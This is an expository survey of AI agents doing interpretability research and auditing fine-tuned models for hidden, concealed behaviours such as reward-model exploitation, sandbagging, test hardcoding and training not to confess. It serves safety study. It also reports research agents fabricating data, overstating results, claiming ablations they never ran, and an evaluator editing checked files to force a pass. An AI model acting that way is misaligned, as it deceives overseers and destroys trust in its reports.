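DAFI describes one feature at a time. To explain a circuit, an agent has to work out how several components perform a task together, usually by replacing one component's output and seeing how the model's answer changes. In 2026, two groups tested how well agents explain circuits. One used circuits that human researchers had already explained, and the other mainly used circuits built to a known design.

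### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known circuit is in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how this model picks the next name in an unfinished sentence. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should name the indirect object, "Mary". The model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of such sentences.

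Wang and colleagues traced most of this ability to 26 heads. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has appeared before. Others carry this information to the last word, "to", where it keeps later heads from attending to "John". Those later heads, called name movers, attend to "Mary" instead and copy that name to the output.

To check the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside it with an average. They then measured the logit difference, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". In the full model it averaged 3.56, enough to make "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The circuit alone kept 87 per cent of that difference.

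### The logit lens

The logit lens translates a component's output into words. Take head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero), one of the three name movers. An agent runs GPT-2 on the sentence about Mary and John and saves the list of numbers, h, that the head writes at "to". It then treats h as if it were the model's final list of activations:

p = softmax(W_U · LayerNorm(h))

As in VocabProj, LayerNorm and W_U give every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "Mary" has the highest probability, the head is writing a vector that the model's last step would decode as "Mary". On sentences of this kind, the name that head 9.9 attends to often gets a probability above 0.9.

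VocabProj uses a feature's fixed direction, while the logit lens uses a component's output on one particular sentence. The logit lens doesn't change the model, so it can't show whether later layers use that output.

### Activation patching

Activation patching can test that. For head 9.9, it takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and record the probability of "Mary".
2. Run it on a second sentence, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to", and save what head 9.9 writes at "to".
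3. Run the original sentence again, but replace the head's output at "to" with the saved one. The later layers then continue as usual.
4. Compare the new probabilities with the first ones.

If "Mary" becomes less likely, the head was contributing to the right answer. If "Alice" becomes more likely, the head's output carries the name itself.

A patch that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because the head may have no effect or may write the same thing on both sentences. For example, a head that encodes only that the second name is repeated would write the same thing for Mary and John as for Alice and Bob. To detect that head, the agent needs a second sentence that repeats the first name, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to".

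Other heads may also compensate for an intervention. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads took over their function. They called eight of these heads backup name movers. An agent that patches one head at a time could easily conclude that an important head does nothing.

Wang and colleagues mostly used a refinement called path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes to later components. This separates a head's direct effect on the answer from its effect through other heads. They used it to identify the three name movers and two heads that make the right name less likely.

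### An agent on six published circuits

Haklay and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.1 the logit lens, activation patching, and a tool that shows which tokens a head attends to. They told it which components belonged to each circuit, so it only had to explain them. The agent studied each component separately, and its instructions required patching. Claude then grouped the components by role.

The six circuits came from earlier papers. Two perform the indirect-object task, one in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-160M. The other four compare years, complete acronyms, recall the colours of objects, and track which object is in which box. The circuits range from 8 attention heads for acronyms to 64 for boxes. The agent made 6,382 tool calls across all its runs, averaging 14.2 calls and 4.5 rounds of experiments per component.

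In the published run on head 9.9, the agent ran good experiments but drew a doubtful conclusion. It began with results showing that the head attends to the person who isn't giving anything, with weights of 0.81 to 0.87. It proposed five hypotheses, including that the head responds only to giving and that it simply attends to names early in the sentence. To test them, it replaced "gave" with phrases such as "talked to" and "listened to", changed the order of the names, and added a third person, and it also patched the head.

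The agent finally described the head as finding the human recipient of an action and promoting that person's name, which is close to Wang and colleagues' account. But because patching did not transfer specific names, the agent also concluded that the head encodes structure rather than the name's identity. That conflicts with its own logit-lens results, in which the head wrote the specific name with a probability near 1, and with Wang and colleagues' finding that name movers copy names in general. More probably, patching failed to transfer the names because the other two name movers were still writing the original name, so changing one head was not enough to change the answer.

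Haklay and colleagues compared the agent with a one-shot version of the same model. For each component, the one-shot version was given a fixed set of results, including patches from ten randomly chosen sentences. GPT-5 then matched each description to one of the roles in the original paper. Both versions did fairly well, with similar results.

By this measure, letting the model choose its own interventions did not help. Both sides of the comparison had patching results, so it doesn't test whether intervention itself helps.

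### Why the tie is hard to interpret

Some of the published answers are questionable. An earlier paper described head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token" head, one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. An agent that noticed this would lose points for disagreeing with the earlier paper.

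The box-tracking circuit has the same problem on a larger scale. The original paper labelled 40 of its heads "value fetchers", meaning that they find the right object and copy it to the output. Haklay and colleagues tested these heads on 500 examples. Only 12 of the 40 attended most strongly to the right object more than half the time, and one did so in 2 per cent of cases. For another head, the logit lens ranked a wrong object first 66 per cent of the time.

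The scoring is also coarse. The judge chooses from a short list of roles, so a rough description may be enough. The year-comparison circuit has only two roles, one covering all the attention heads and the other all the MLPs (the blocks of neurons in each layer that process each token separately). The judge also scores only the final description, so the agent gets no credit for its tests with new verbs and extra people, even though they could give better grounds for the same answer.

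The most serious problem is that Claude could give one of the answers without doing the analysis. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the indirect-object circuit without any tools, it listed the heads and their roles, including all three name movers by number. GPT-5, the judge, also reproduced much of the circuit, with some mistakes. Claude didn't mention during its analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions avoided the paper's terms, so the researchers could easily have missed this.

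An agent can also get an answer without experiments by guessing, even if it hasn't memorised the answer. Claude said it did not know the box-tracking circuit, but when asked how such a circuit might work, it guessed a procedure much like the published one. This was probably feasible because there are only a few sensible ways to find an object in a list of boxes.

### The noise test

To see how much the agent relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues gradually scrambled the results from the indirect-object task. For a noise level α between 0 and 1, the agent received

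(1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result

For the logit lens, scrambling means shuffling the probabilities among the tokens. Both the agent and the one-shot version did much worse once α exceeded 0.7. Both were therefore using the data, because noise should make little difference if they were reciting the paper.

Their resistance to smaller amounts of noise doesn't necessarily indicate memorisation. Suppose the real probability of "Mary" is 0.9. At α = 0.7, "Mary" still gets at least 0.27, while a random word gets about 0.63. Over ten sentences, the random word will usually change but the right name will get at least 0.27 every time, so a careful reader could find the pattern without knowing the circuit.

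The test also can't rule out that memory of the published circuit helped the agent when the results were clean. An agent that partly remembers name movers will recognise one in the data more easily. Testing the agent on an unpublished circuit would be more informative.

### Scoring groups by swapping weights

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a score that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model. For each pair of heads, the researchers first swapped the weights that determine where a head attends (KQ) and then, separately, the weights that determine what it writes (OV). They measured how far each swap changed the model's next-token probabilities on 40 examples, and averaged the two:

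distance = ½(√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

The distances then show how well a grouping separates the heads. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's silhouette score is (b − a)/max(a, b). It approaches 1 when the head is much closer to its own group than to any other, and is negative when the head is closer to another group. The table gives the average score for each circuit.

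| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent's groups are better than random ones but usually worse than the published ones. The agent's results are again hard to distinguish from the one-shot version's. On the first four circuits, the gaps between them are no larger than the typical variation between runs.

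Even the published groups score no higher than 0.21, which could plausibly mean either that those groups are loose or that the measure is a poor guide to shared function. For example, two heads in different layers might do the same job on differently encoded information, so swapping their weights would break the model even though they share a function.

The score also doesn't depend on how the agent describes a group. If the agent put the three name movers together but described them as detecting punctuation, the score would not change. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept, useful mainly for choosing among several runs on the same circuit. Higher-scoring groupings tended to agree better with the published ones on four of the five circuits, but on Pythia-160M there was almost no relationship.

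### Circuits with known answers

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, by Khan, Kohli and colleagues, addresses memorisation by using circuits with known designs that no famous paper has covered. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, contains 84 small transformers with 163 labelled components. Each transformer started as a short program for a task such as sorting or counting. Earlier researchers had compiled the programs into networks, then retrained the networks to make their weights look more natural while keeping each step in its assigned component. The program therefore gives the correct role of every component.

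Khan and colleagues' agent, HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), receives the list of components and five input-output examples. For each component, it makes observations, proposes a role, and writes code to test the proposal by intervening on the model. If the test refutes the proposal, HyVE tries again, up to three times. After studying every component, it describes the task as a whole.

One of the simplest circuits shows what the intervention adds. For each token in a sequence, the model outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Given c, x, a, it returns 0, 1/2, 1/3. A few examples like this are enough to guess the task, but they don't show how the model does it. The circuit has two components. An MLP in the first layer detects each "x", and an attention head in the second layer averages the results. Another network could produce identical outputs by using an attention head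 to find the "x" tokens and a later MLP to calculate the fraction.

HyVE, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, first compared the MLP's outputs for different tokens. The output for "x" was about 2.65 away from the others, which were within 0.07 of one another. This showed that the MLP distinguishes "x", but not that the rest of the model uses the distinction. HyVE then replaced the MLP's output for an "x" with its output for a "c". The model's answer moved about 97 per cent of the way to what it would have been for a real "c". On the sequence c, x, a, such a change would turn the model's answers from 0, 1/2, 1/3 into roughly 0, 0, 0. Replacing the output for a "c" with the output for an "x" had a 99 per cent effect.

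HyVE did less well on the attention head. It correctly said that the head computes the running fraction, but added that it attends mainly to "x" tokens. The head actually attends equally to every token so far and averages the MLP's signals, so the third answer is (0 + 1 + 0)/3. The proposed test replaces the head's output with its average value, which could show that the model needs the head but not how the head works. Reading the attention weights would have shown whether the head attends equally to all tokens so far or mainly to "x" tokens.

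### How well HyVE did

Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models. They scored whether it chose the right role from five categories, how well it described each component, and whether it identified the overall task. Two language models judged the descriptions and the tasks, and the lower of their scores counted.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
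|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component role | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Component description (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Overall task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The role scores are less impressive than they look. Every attention head in the benchmark is either an "aggregator", which summarises several positions, or a "router", which copies information between positions. The MLPs have three possible roles, and 72 of the 120 are "mappers", which transform each position separately. An agent that called every attention head an aggregator and every MLP a mapper would be right 64 per cent of the time without running any experiments. The description scores are a better measure of understanding, and the best of them is only 0.59.

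HyVE's first hypotheses were usually reasonable. One of the researchers checked 17 components and found that with GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini, the hypothesis followed fully from the observations for 16 of them. Most failures came in planning and running the tests. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, scoring 1.71 out of 2 with human raters, but almost half its code failed. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its test plans scored only 1.24, often because they checked just part of the hypothesis. The raters agreed only moderately on these scores. Many of the coding errors were routine, such as mismatched array sizes or a missing start-of-sequence marker, and newer models probably make fewer of them.

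Khan and colleagues also removed the validation stage, so HyVE had to submit its first hypothesis untested. Its accuracy on the overall task fell from 83 to 69 per cent with Gemini and from 75 to 65 per cent with Claude, but by only three points with GPT-5.4 and one with Qwen. Validation seems to help most when the agent's code works. But part of the benefit may come from the second and third attempts, not from the interventions. A fairer comparison would let HyVE revise its hypotheses using observations alone.

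Khan and colleagues also gave Claude Code the same model as HyVE, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the same information on 31 circuits, but no fixed procedure. It identified the overall task as often as HyVE did, 76.7 per cent of the time, but did worse on the components. It intervened on the model being studied in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observations, and in the other 4 it inferred the task from the examples without loading the model. An agent can therefore do well at identifying the overall task while skipping the experiments that would explain the circuit.

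### An arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B

The small transformers are much tidier than ordinary language models, so Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit in Llama-3-8B that solves problems of the form A + B + C. Another group had identified the circuit in a paper published after the reported training cutoffs of the three models that ran the agent. The version used here has ten components, five of which are attention heads that carry the numbers to the final token, where the model computes the answer.

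Khan and colleagues themselves used targeted interventions to work out the components' roles, and three people rated HyVE's descriptions. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, eight of the ten descriptions were correct and two partly correct. With GPT-5.4, six were correct, three partly correct and one wrong. With Gemini, the best model on the benchmark's overall task, one was correct and seven were wrong.

Gemini's main mistake was to treat information it could read in the model as proof that the model uses that information. The circuit is a good test of this because it includes four components that look important but aren't. For the MLP in layer 31, the logit lens puts the right answer among the top five tokens on 57 per cent of problems. Yet setting the MLP's output to zero reduces the model's accuracy only from 100 to 99 per cent, while zeroing head 16.21, which carries the first number, reduces it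 to 19 per cent.

The circuit also has backups, as the indirect-object circuit does. HyVE, running on Claude, first proposed that head 16.1 was a main carrier of the third number. Disabling the head made no difference, so HyVE rejected the hypothesis. It then proposed that 16.1 was a backup for heads 15.3 and 15.31, and tested this by disabling all three together. The researchers' own measurements show the same pattern:

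| Heads disabled | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 15.3 | 75% |
| 15.3 and 15.31 | 41% |
| 15.3, 15.31 and 16.1 | 12% |

This is the best example of an agent using intervention well. When a patch or deletion of head 16.1 had no effect, HyVE found a hypothesis that explained the result and designed a new experiment to check it, rather than concluding that the head was irrelevant. But the case involves only ten components in one circuit, and someone had already located them all.

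### Agents that can run any code

Some agents can run any experiment they can program, rather than choosing from a fixed set of tools. *You and Your Research Agent* (2025) describes the interpretability company Goodfire's experience with one called Scribe, which works in a live notebook where it can load a model once and then experiment on it step by step. In an early trial, Goodfire asked Scribe to find interesting features in Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. Scribe found a feature for ribosomal RNA that human researchers had already reported.

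Goodfire's main difficulty was deciding which results to believe. Tests can show whether code works, but research findings have no equivalent check. The agents also tended to be too optimistic. When a bug or a failed download blocked them, they sometimes made up data. They also presented weak results as meaningful and mistook bugs that gave 100 per cent accuracy for breakthroughs. Goodfire reduced these problems by having a second model review the work, but human review remained the bottleneck.

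Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an agent to do some of this checking. MechEvalAgent reads a project's report, reruns its code, and tests whether the findings hold for new data or another model. The researchers applied it to 30 interpretability projects, 20 by an agent built on Scribe and 10 by people. Over 90 per cent had at least one reproducibility failure, but the checklist was strict and also covered missing packages and repeated code, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean that a finding was wrong.

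Some of the failures undermined the findings. In one project, the agent tried to replicate the indirect-object circuit and reported that its results strongly supported the hypothesis. But its circuit kept −4.2 per cent of the model's logit difference, compared with 87 per cent for Wang and colleagues' circuit. On average, then, the agent's circuit gave "John" a slightly higher logit than "Mary". Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent had memorised the published conclusion. In another project, on how a model handles unanswerable questions, removing the agent's circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components.

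MechEvalAgent caught 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers found, and 51 that the reviewers had missed. Its agreement with the reviewers fell from over 80 per cent to about 45 per cent when it could read only the reports, or could read the code but not run it. According to *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about the same system, agents sometimes claim to have removed components to test their importance when the code shows that they didn't. The talk also notes that researchers don't yet have good ways to evaluate the evaluating agents. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was checking to justify a pass, even though its instructions forbade this.

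## Agents that search for hidden behaviours (AuditBench, 2026)

An agent that explains a circuit starts with a list of components, whereas investigators in an auditing game start with a whole model and very little information. One group trains the model to behave badly in a particular way and to conceal it, and the investigators try to find the behaviour without being told what it is. Several projects in 2025 used these games or similar tests and gave investigators different kinds of access.

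In the best-known auditing game, run by Anthropic, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training, and to hide this aim. Four human teams investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only converse with the model and didn't find it. This suggests that wider access helps, but it doesn't show that interpretability made the difference, because the successful teams could also search the training data.

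Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes the same game with agents in place of people. An agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data won 13 per cent of the time. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42 per cent. Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. The researchers had developed the agent on this game, so the figures may overstate its ability.

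*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) asked a human team to identify models that deliberately underperform on evaluations. Relying mainly on transcripts and prompts, the team classified one of the five models correctly and wrongly suspected all three harmless ones. When they could also train the models, they got two right. Black-box methods clearly weren't enough here. The team also had probes, simple classifiers meant to detect signs of deception in activations. These would have led to somewhat better answers, but the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

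Internal access helped most in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025). The researchers compared the activations of 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking, with those of the original models on the first few tokens of unrelated web text. They translated the differences into tokens and also used them to steer the models. GPT-5, given these results and allowed to send five prompts, identified the broad training objective for 91 per cent of the models. With fifty prompts and no internal results, it did so for 39 per cent. The traces seem specific to narrow fine-tuning. When the researchers mixed an equal amount of ordinary text into the training data, no agent's average grade rose above the minimum for naming the broad topic.

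These projects used different models, tools and investigators, so their results don't show which tools are worth having. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) kept the investigator and models the same and changed only the tools.

### Fourteen behaviours, four ways to train each

AuditBench contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. Each plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in nearly every reply, while others need a trigger. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and another expresses scepticism about regulating AI only when the conversation turns to specific legislation.

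Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour in two ways. For the transcript-trained models, they had another model act out the behaviour in conversations and trained the target on those conversations. Half of the 6,000 conversations for each behaviour began with ordinary requests. For the document-trained models, they generated 40,000 fictional texts in which researchers discover the behaviour in PRISM-4. Only the document-trained models have therefore read descriptions of their own behaviour.

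When the researchers asked the models about themselves, the document-trained models confessed on about 51 per cent of test prompts and the transcript-trained ones on about 9 per cent. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned from conversations in which a rewriting program had replaced every admission. In KTO, which uses examples of both good and bad answers, the training data also included confessions marked as bad. After KTO, the confession rates were about 2 per cent for document-trained models and 1 per cent for transcript-trained ones. Combining the two methods of implanting a behaviour with the two methods of concealing it gives four versions of each behaviour.

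An error in the KTO data affected the first set of models. In about 11 per cent of the training pairs, the answer marked as good was a user's message, so some models learned to invent the user's next reply after finishing their own. The researchers found such replies in a fifth of the investigation transcripts they sampled, nearly all from KTO models. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of responses with invented user replies fell from 66.3 to 0.6 per cent on a targeted test.

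### The investigator and its tools

The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It can always chat with the target, including over several turns. It keeps a research log and writes a file on each behaviour it suspects. It is instructed to follow good experimental practice by keeping several hypotheses active, changing one thing at a time, and testing inputs close to a suspected trigger as well as a neutral case.

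At the end, Haiku submits up to ten guesses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether any of them captures the implanted behaviour. The researchers gave Haiku either chat alone or chat plus one of 12 tools, and ran each of these 13 settings 16 times on every model.

| Access | What the agent chooses | What it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Messages | The target's replies |
| Three text tools | Text for the target to respond to outside ordinary chat | The target's text |
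| The same three with a prompt writer | A hint, and a batch of 20 or 100 prompts | Every prompt with its output |
| Petri, an automated auditing program | Which finished conversations to open | Summaries and transcripts of 50 conversations |
| Two steering tools | Messages | Normal and steered replies side by side |
| Sparse autoencoder | Nothing | The features active on 50 fixed prompts |
| Logit lens | Nothing | The tokens it decodes on those prompts |
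| Activation oracle | Nothing | Descriptions in words of the activations on those prompts |

The prompt writer is a separate model. The agent can give it a hint, such as a topic to explore. The prompt writer then produces a varied batch of prompts, runs the target on all of them and returns the results.

### Varied prompts helped more than internal access

With chat alone, Haiku found the hidden behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The text tools on their own did not improve on this, with success rates between 34.5 and 35.0 per cent. With the same tools and a prompt writer, the success rate was between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent.

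The prompt writer was also Claude Haiku 4.5, and an agent with one of the plain text tools could have sent the same prompts itself. The gain of at least 16 points therefore came without a more capable model or a new kind of access. Supplied exemplars had a similar effect in FIND.

The prompt writer changed two things at once, though. The agent could collect 100 outputs in one call instead of one at a time, and the researchers had told the prompt writer which sorts of prompts tend to work. Some of the gain may therefore reflect the researchers' expertise rather than the greater variety. Giving the investigator the same advice and letting it send its own prompts in batches would separate the two.

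How a model was trained mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all the tools, Haiku succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and then given supervised training not to confess. It succeeded in 22.2 per cent of runs on the hardest models, which were trained on transcripts and then with KTO. On these models, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. The prompt writers' large average advantage therefore comes from the other models.

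Some of that advantage may also be specific to the benchmark. The tool that has the target continue plain text worked particularly well on document-trained models, as Sheshadri and colleagues expected, because continuing text resembles how those models learned their behaviour. A company would have no reason to expect the same benefit with a model that developed an unwanted behaviour during ordinary training.

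The white-box tools' results also depended on how the models were trained. On the easiest models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, though the prompt writers did better. On the KTO models they lowered it, by 3.5 points where the behaviour came from documents and 3.8 where it came from transcripts. Each tool had 224 runs on each kind of model, so these differences have a standard error of up to three or four points. Even the gain isn't certain, and the losses could be chance, so it is safer to conclude that the white-box tools didn't help on the KTO models than that they did harm.

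### Two behaviours that chat alone usually missed

Some large effects on particular behaviours don't show up in the averages. On the easiest version of the model that opposes AI regulation, Haiku found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the sparse autoencoder. The tool listed features related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems, so the agent asked about AI policy until the target showed its bias, objecting to regulation of AI but not to regulation in other fields.

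The autoencoder revealed the topic, and the agent then uncovered the behaviour through ordinary conversation. A chat-only agent could have had the same conversation, but it rarely raised the subject. Other tools revealed the topic more reliably. The activation oracle led to success in 14 of 16 runs, and two of the prompt-writer tools did so in 15.

The tool that worked on the model that praises Anthropic's researchers was a prompt writer, and none of the white-box tools helped. The prompt writer had the target write the user's side of a conversation, and the target produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, like those in its training data. Haiku then compared how the target treated people from different AI companies. Haiku identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one. Both models had been through supervised training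 not to confess.

### The tool-to-agent gap

Before giving the tools to Haiku, Sheshadri and colleagues tested them without an agent. They ran each tool on a model and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been told the model's hidden behaviour, whether each output was strong evidence of it. A tool passed on that model if at least a tenth of its outputs were judged strong evidence. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to improve the agent's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

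One problem is that agents underuse good tools. When Haiku had the plain-text tool without a prompt writer, it did not use it at all in two thirds of the runs. The version with a prompt writer reliably brought out some behaviours in document-trained models, but with the plain version Haiku found those behaviours only about 15 per cent of the time. Haiku also tended to use the text tools too cautiously, sending inputs that barely changed the target's answer.

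Another reason is that tools can distract an agent from useful work. Petri held about 318 conversations with each target, mostly built around opportunities for sabotage, and kept the 50 that its judge rated most worrying or bizarre. Few of the 14 hidden behaviours involve sabotage. Agents that read summaries of those 50 conversations questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as whether the target wanted to preserve itself. Chat-only agents almost never raised these ideas.

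One of the steering tools caused a similar problem. It added a direction meant to make the target model more honest, but steered targets often reported faults they didn't have. Haiku detected the difference between the steered and normal replies and investigated the false reports. On the easiest targets, Petri lowered the success rate by 5 points and honesty steering by 11.

The remaining reason is that recognising evidence is easier than thinking of the right hypothesis. One of the 14 behaviours is hardcoding test cases. Suppose a user asks for a program that no one could write and supplies two tests, expecting 7 for one input and 12 for another. The model writes a program that returns 7 and 12 for those inputs and presents it as a complete solution. In this model, the autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a good clue,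 but Haiku responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding. It needed to give the model an impossible problem with tests attached and inspect the code.

Agents could also misread evidence in plain English. Another model becomes much peppier as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this growing enthusiasm directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

This last cause would produce some gap however well the agent used the tool, because a judge that has been told that a model hardcodes tests can see at once why a feature about input formats matters, while the agent has to infer the behaviour from the feature. Sheshadri and colleagues also ran a stricter test, which gives a fairer comparison with the investigator because a fresh copy of Haiku read a tool's outputs and made ten guesses without being given the answer.

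But neither test used quite the same evidence as the investigation. For the autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle, the tests without an agent used a single question, "What is your goal?", while the investigator received results from 50 prompts. The larger set contains more clues but also more noise, so a tool could pass the single-question test and still be hard to use in the investigation.

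Agents in SAEScientist-Bench also ignored good evidence they had found. Taylor and colleagues' human team did the same when it set aside its probes. The probes had also produced false alarms, so the team's distrust was reasonable even though it hurt its results.

### Internal readings without experiments

The autoencoder, logit-lens and activation-oracle tools accept no input from the agent. Each returns results for the same 50 prompts, most of which are questions to the target about itself, such as what it would do differently if nobody were monitoring it. The activation oracle answers only one default question, five times at each token.

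The agent therefore can't use these tools to test a hypothesis. If it suspects that the target is biased against AI regulation, it could write matching passages about an AI bill and an aviation bill, and compare which features respond. InterpAgent does this with its matched sentences. For the model that favours Anthropic's staff, the agent might submit the same essay once as an Anthropic researcher and once as a student. AuditBench's tools can't show the activations for either experiment. None of the fixed prompts comes from someone who claims to work at Anthropic, which probably explains why the white-box tools didn't help with that model.

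AuditBench tests whether a fixed set of internal readings helps an agent that otherwise investigates by chatting. It doesn't test whether the same agent would do better if it could take readings on inputs it chose. Agents in FIND could choose their inputs freely and didn't always design good experiments, but an agent with a particular suspicion at least knows which comparison to make.

The fixed readings helped even with a behaviour like the bias against AI regulation, which is surprising because that bias appears only when the conversation turns to legislation. One possible explanation is that traces of narrow training show up even when a model reads unrelated text, as Minder and colleagues found. These traces may also help explain why the document-trained models were easier to audit. All their documents for a given behaviour were about that behaviour, whereas half of the transcripts came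 from ordinary requests, and mixing in unrelated data weakened the traces in Minder and colleagues' experiments. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the ordinary requests in their transcripts went to a model that was acting out the behaviour, so their mixture wasn't identical to Minder and colleagues'.

The filters on the autoencoder's output may also matter. The raw lists were too long for the agent to use, so the researchers had Haiku remove features it judged too general. They told it to keep features about specific topics and reject those about the assistant's communication style or capabilities. A feature about AI regulation would pass, but flattery and rising enthusiasm are matters of style, so the filter may have removed the best evidence of those behaviours before the agent saw it.

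The two steering tools change the target's activations as it replies to messages the agent writes. These are real interventions, but the researchers fixed the direction and strength in advance. They derived the honesty direction for each model from a single question with one honest and one dishonest answer.

A better steering direction seems to make the honesty tool much more effective. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a replacement tool with a different steering method and a new set of contrasting examples. On the document-trained models, agents with this tool found the hidden behaviour 83 to 91 per cent of the time, compared with 35 to 39 per cent for the original tool. (The original figures probably predate the correction of the KTO models.) The agent could take the same actions in both cases, so the original tool did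 poorly largely because of its design. The researchers credit both changes, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects. It also doesn't cover the transcript-trained models, where nearly every tool struggled.

### One base model, narrow behaviours and a small investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues' main results all come from versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and they warn that the tools may perform differently on other models. They also implanted the same behaviours in a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, and confirmed that it displayed and concealed them, but didn't use it in the main comparison of tools.

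Some of AuditBench's models may not display their behaviours clearly enough for a fair test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compared 13 of them with an unmodified Qwen3-14B, using preregistered criteria. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it. The confidence interval for the difference between its rate and the unmodified model's also had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points. Seven of the 13 passed.

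That check probably used the smaller Qwen versions, so it doesn't contradict Sheshadri and colleagues' finding that all 56 Llama models displayed their behaviours more than the original Llama did. But a model could meet that standard while showing its behaviour only occasionally. An investigator could then ask exactly the right question and see nothing unusual, and part of the agent's low success rate would be due to the weak behaviour rather than a poor search.

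Sheshadri and colleagues also acknowledge that narrow fine-tuning may make their models easier to audit than models whose problems arise more diffusely. This matters most for the white-box tools, whose modest gains may be overstated because they could depend on traces that a realistic model would not have. On the other hand, none of AuditBench's tools compares the target's activations with the original model's, the method that worked so well for Minder and colleagues. A developer auditing its own model would normally have an earlier version to compare it with.

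Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when the researchers chose it, and much stronger models now exist. A stronger investigator might use the text tools more boldly and recognise what a feature about programming formats implies. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that prompt writers may matter less as agents improve. But in their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still consider it an open challenge to make mechanistic tools give agents exceptional gains.

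The scoring is generous to the agent. Haiku is told that the model has an implanted behaviour, and it succeeds if at least one of its ten guesses is right. All 56 models have an implanted behaviour, so AuditBench can't measure how often an agent would wrongly report one in a harmless model. Taylor and colleagues included harmless models in their game, and before the human team could train the models, it suspected all of them, including the harmless ones.

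## Tools that translate activations into text

In AuditBench, the agent could read an activation oracle's output but couldn't choose the question or the text that produced the activations. Researchers designed the tool to allow both, so an agent can send text to the target model, ask the oracle about the resulting activations, and read the answer in words. The agent still works only with text, but it can ask about internal states that it would otherwise receive as thousands of unlabelled numbers.

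The drawback of an oracle is that the agent's evidence now depends on a second trained model. The oracle interprets a measurement and may be wrong, whereas MAIA's `system.neuron` returned the measurement itself.

### How an activation oracle works

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a copy of the target model, called the oracle, to answer questions about activations. They built on an earlier method called LatentQA, which Barez and colleagues illustrate with a prompt telling a model to "evoke a brief sense of triumphant hubris" in its next reply. A program saves the activations while the model processes the prompt, and pairs them with a question about how the assistant will respond. The oracle receives the activations and the question, but not the prompt. The correct answer mentions self-assured victory.

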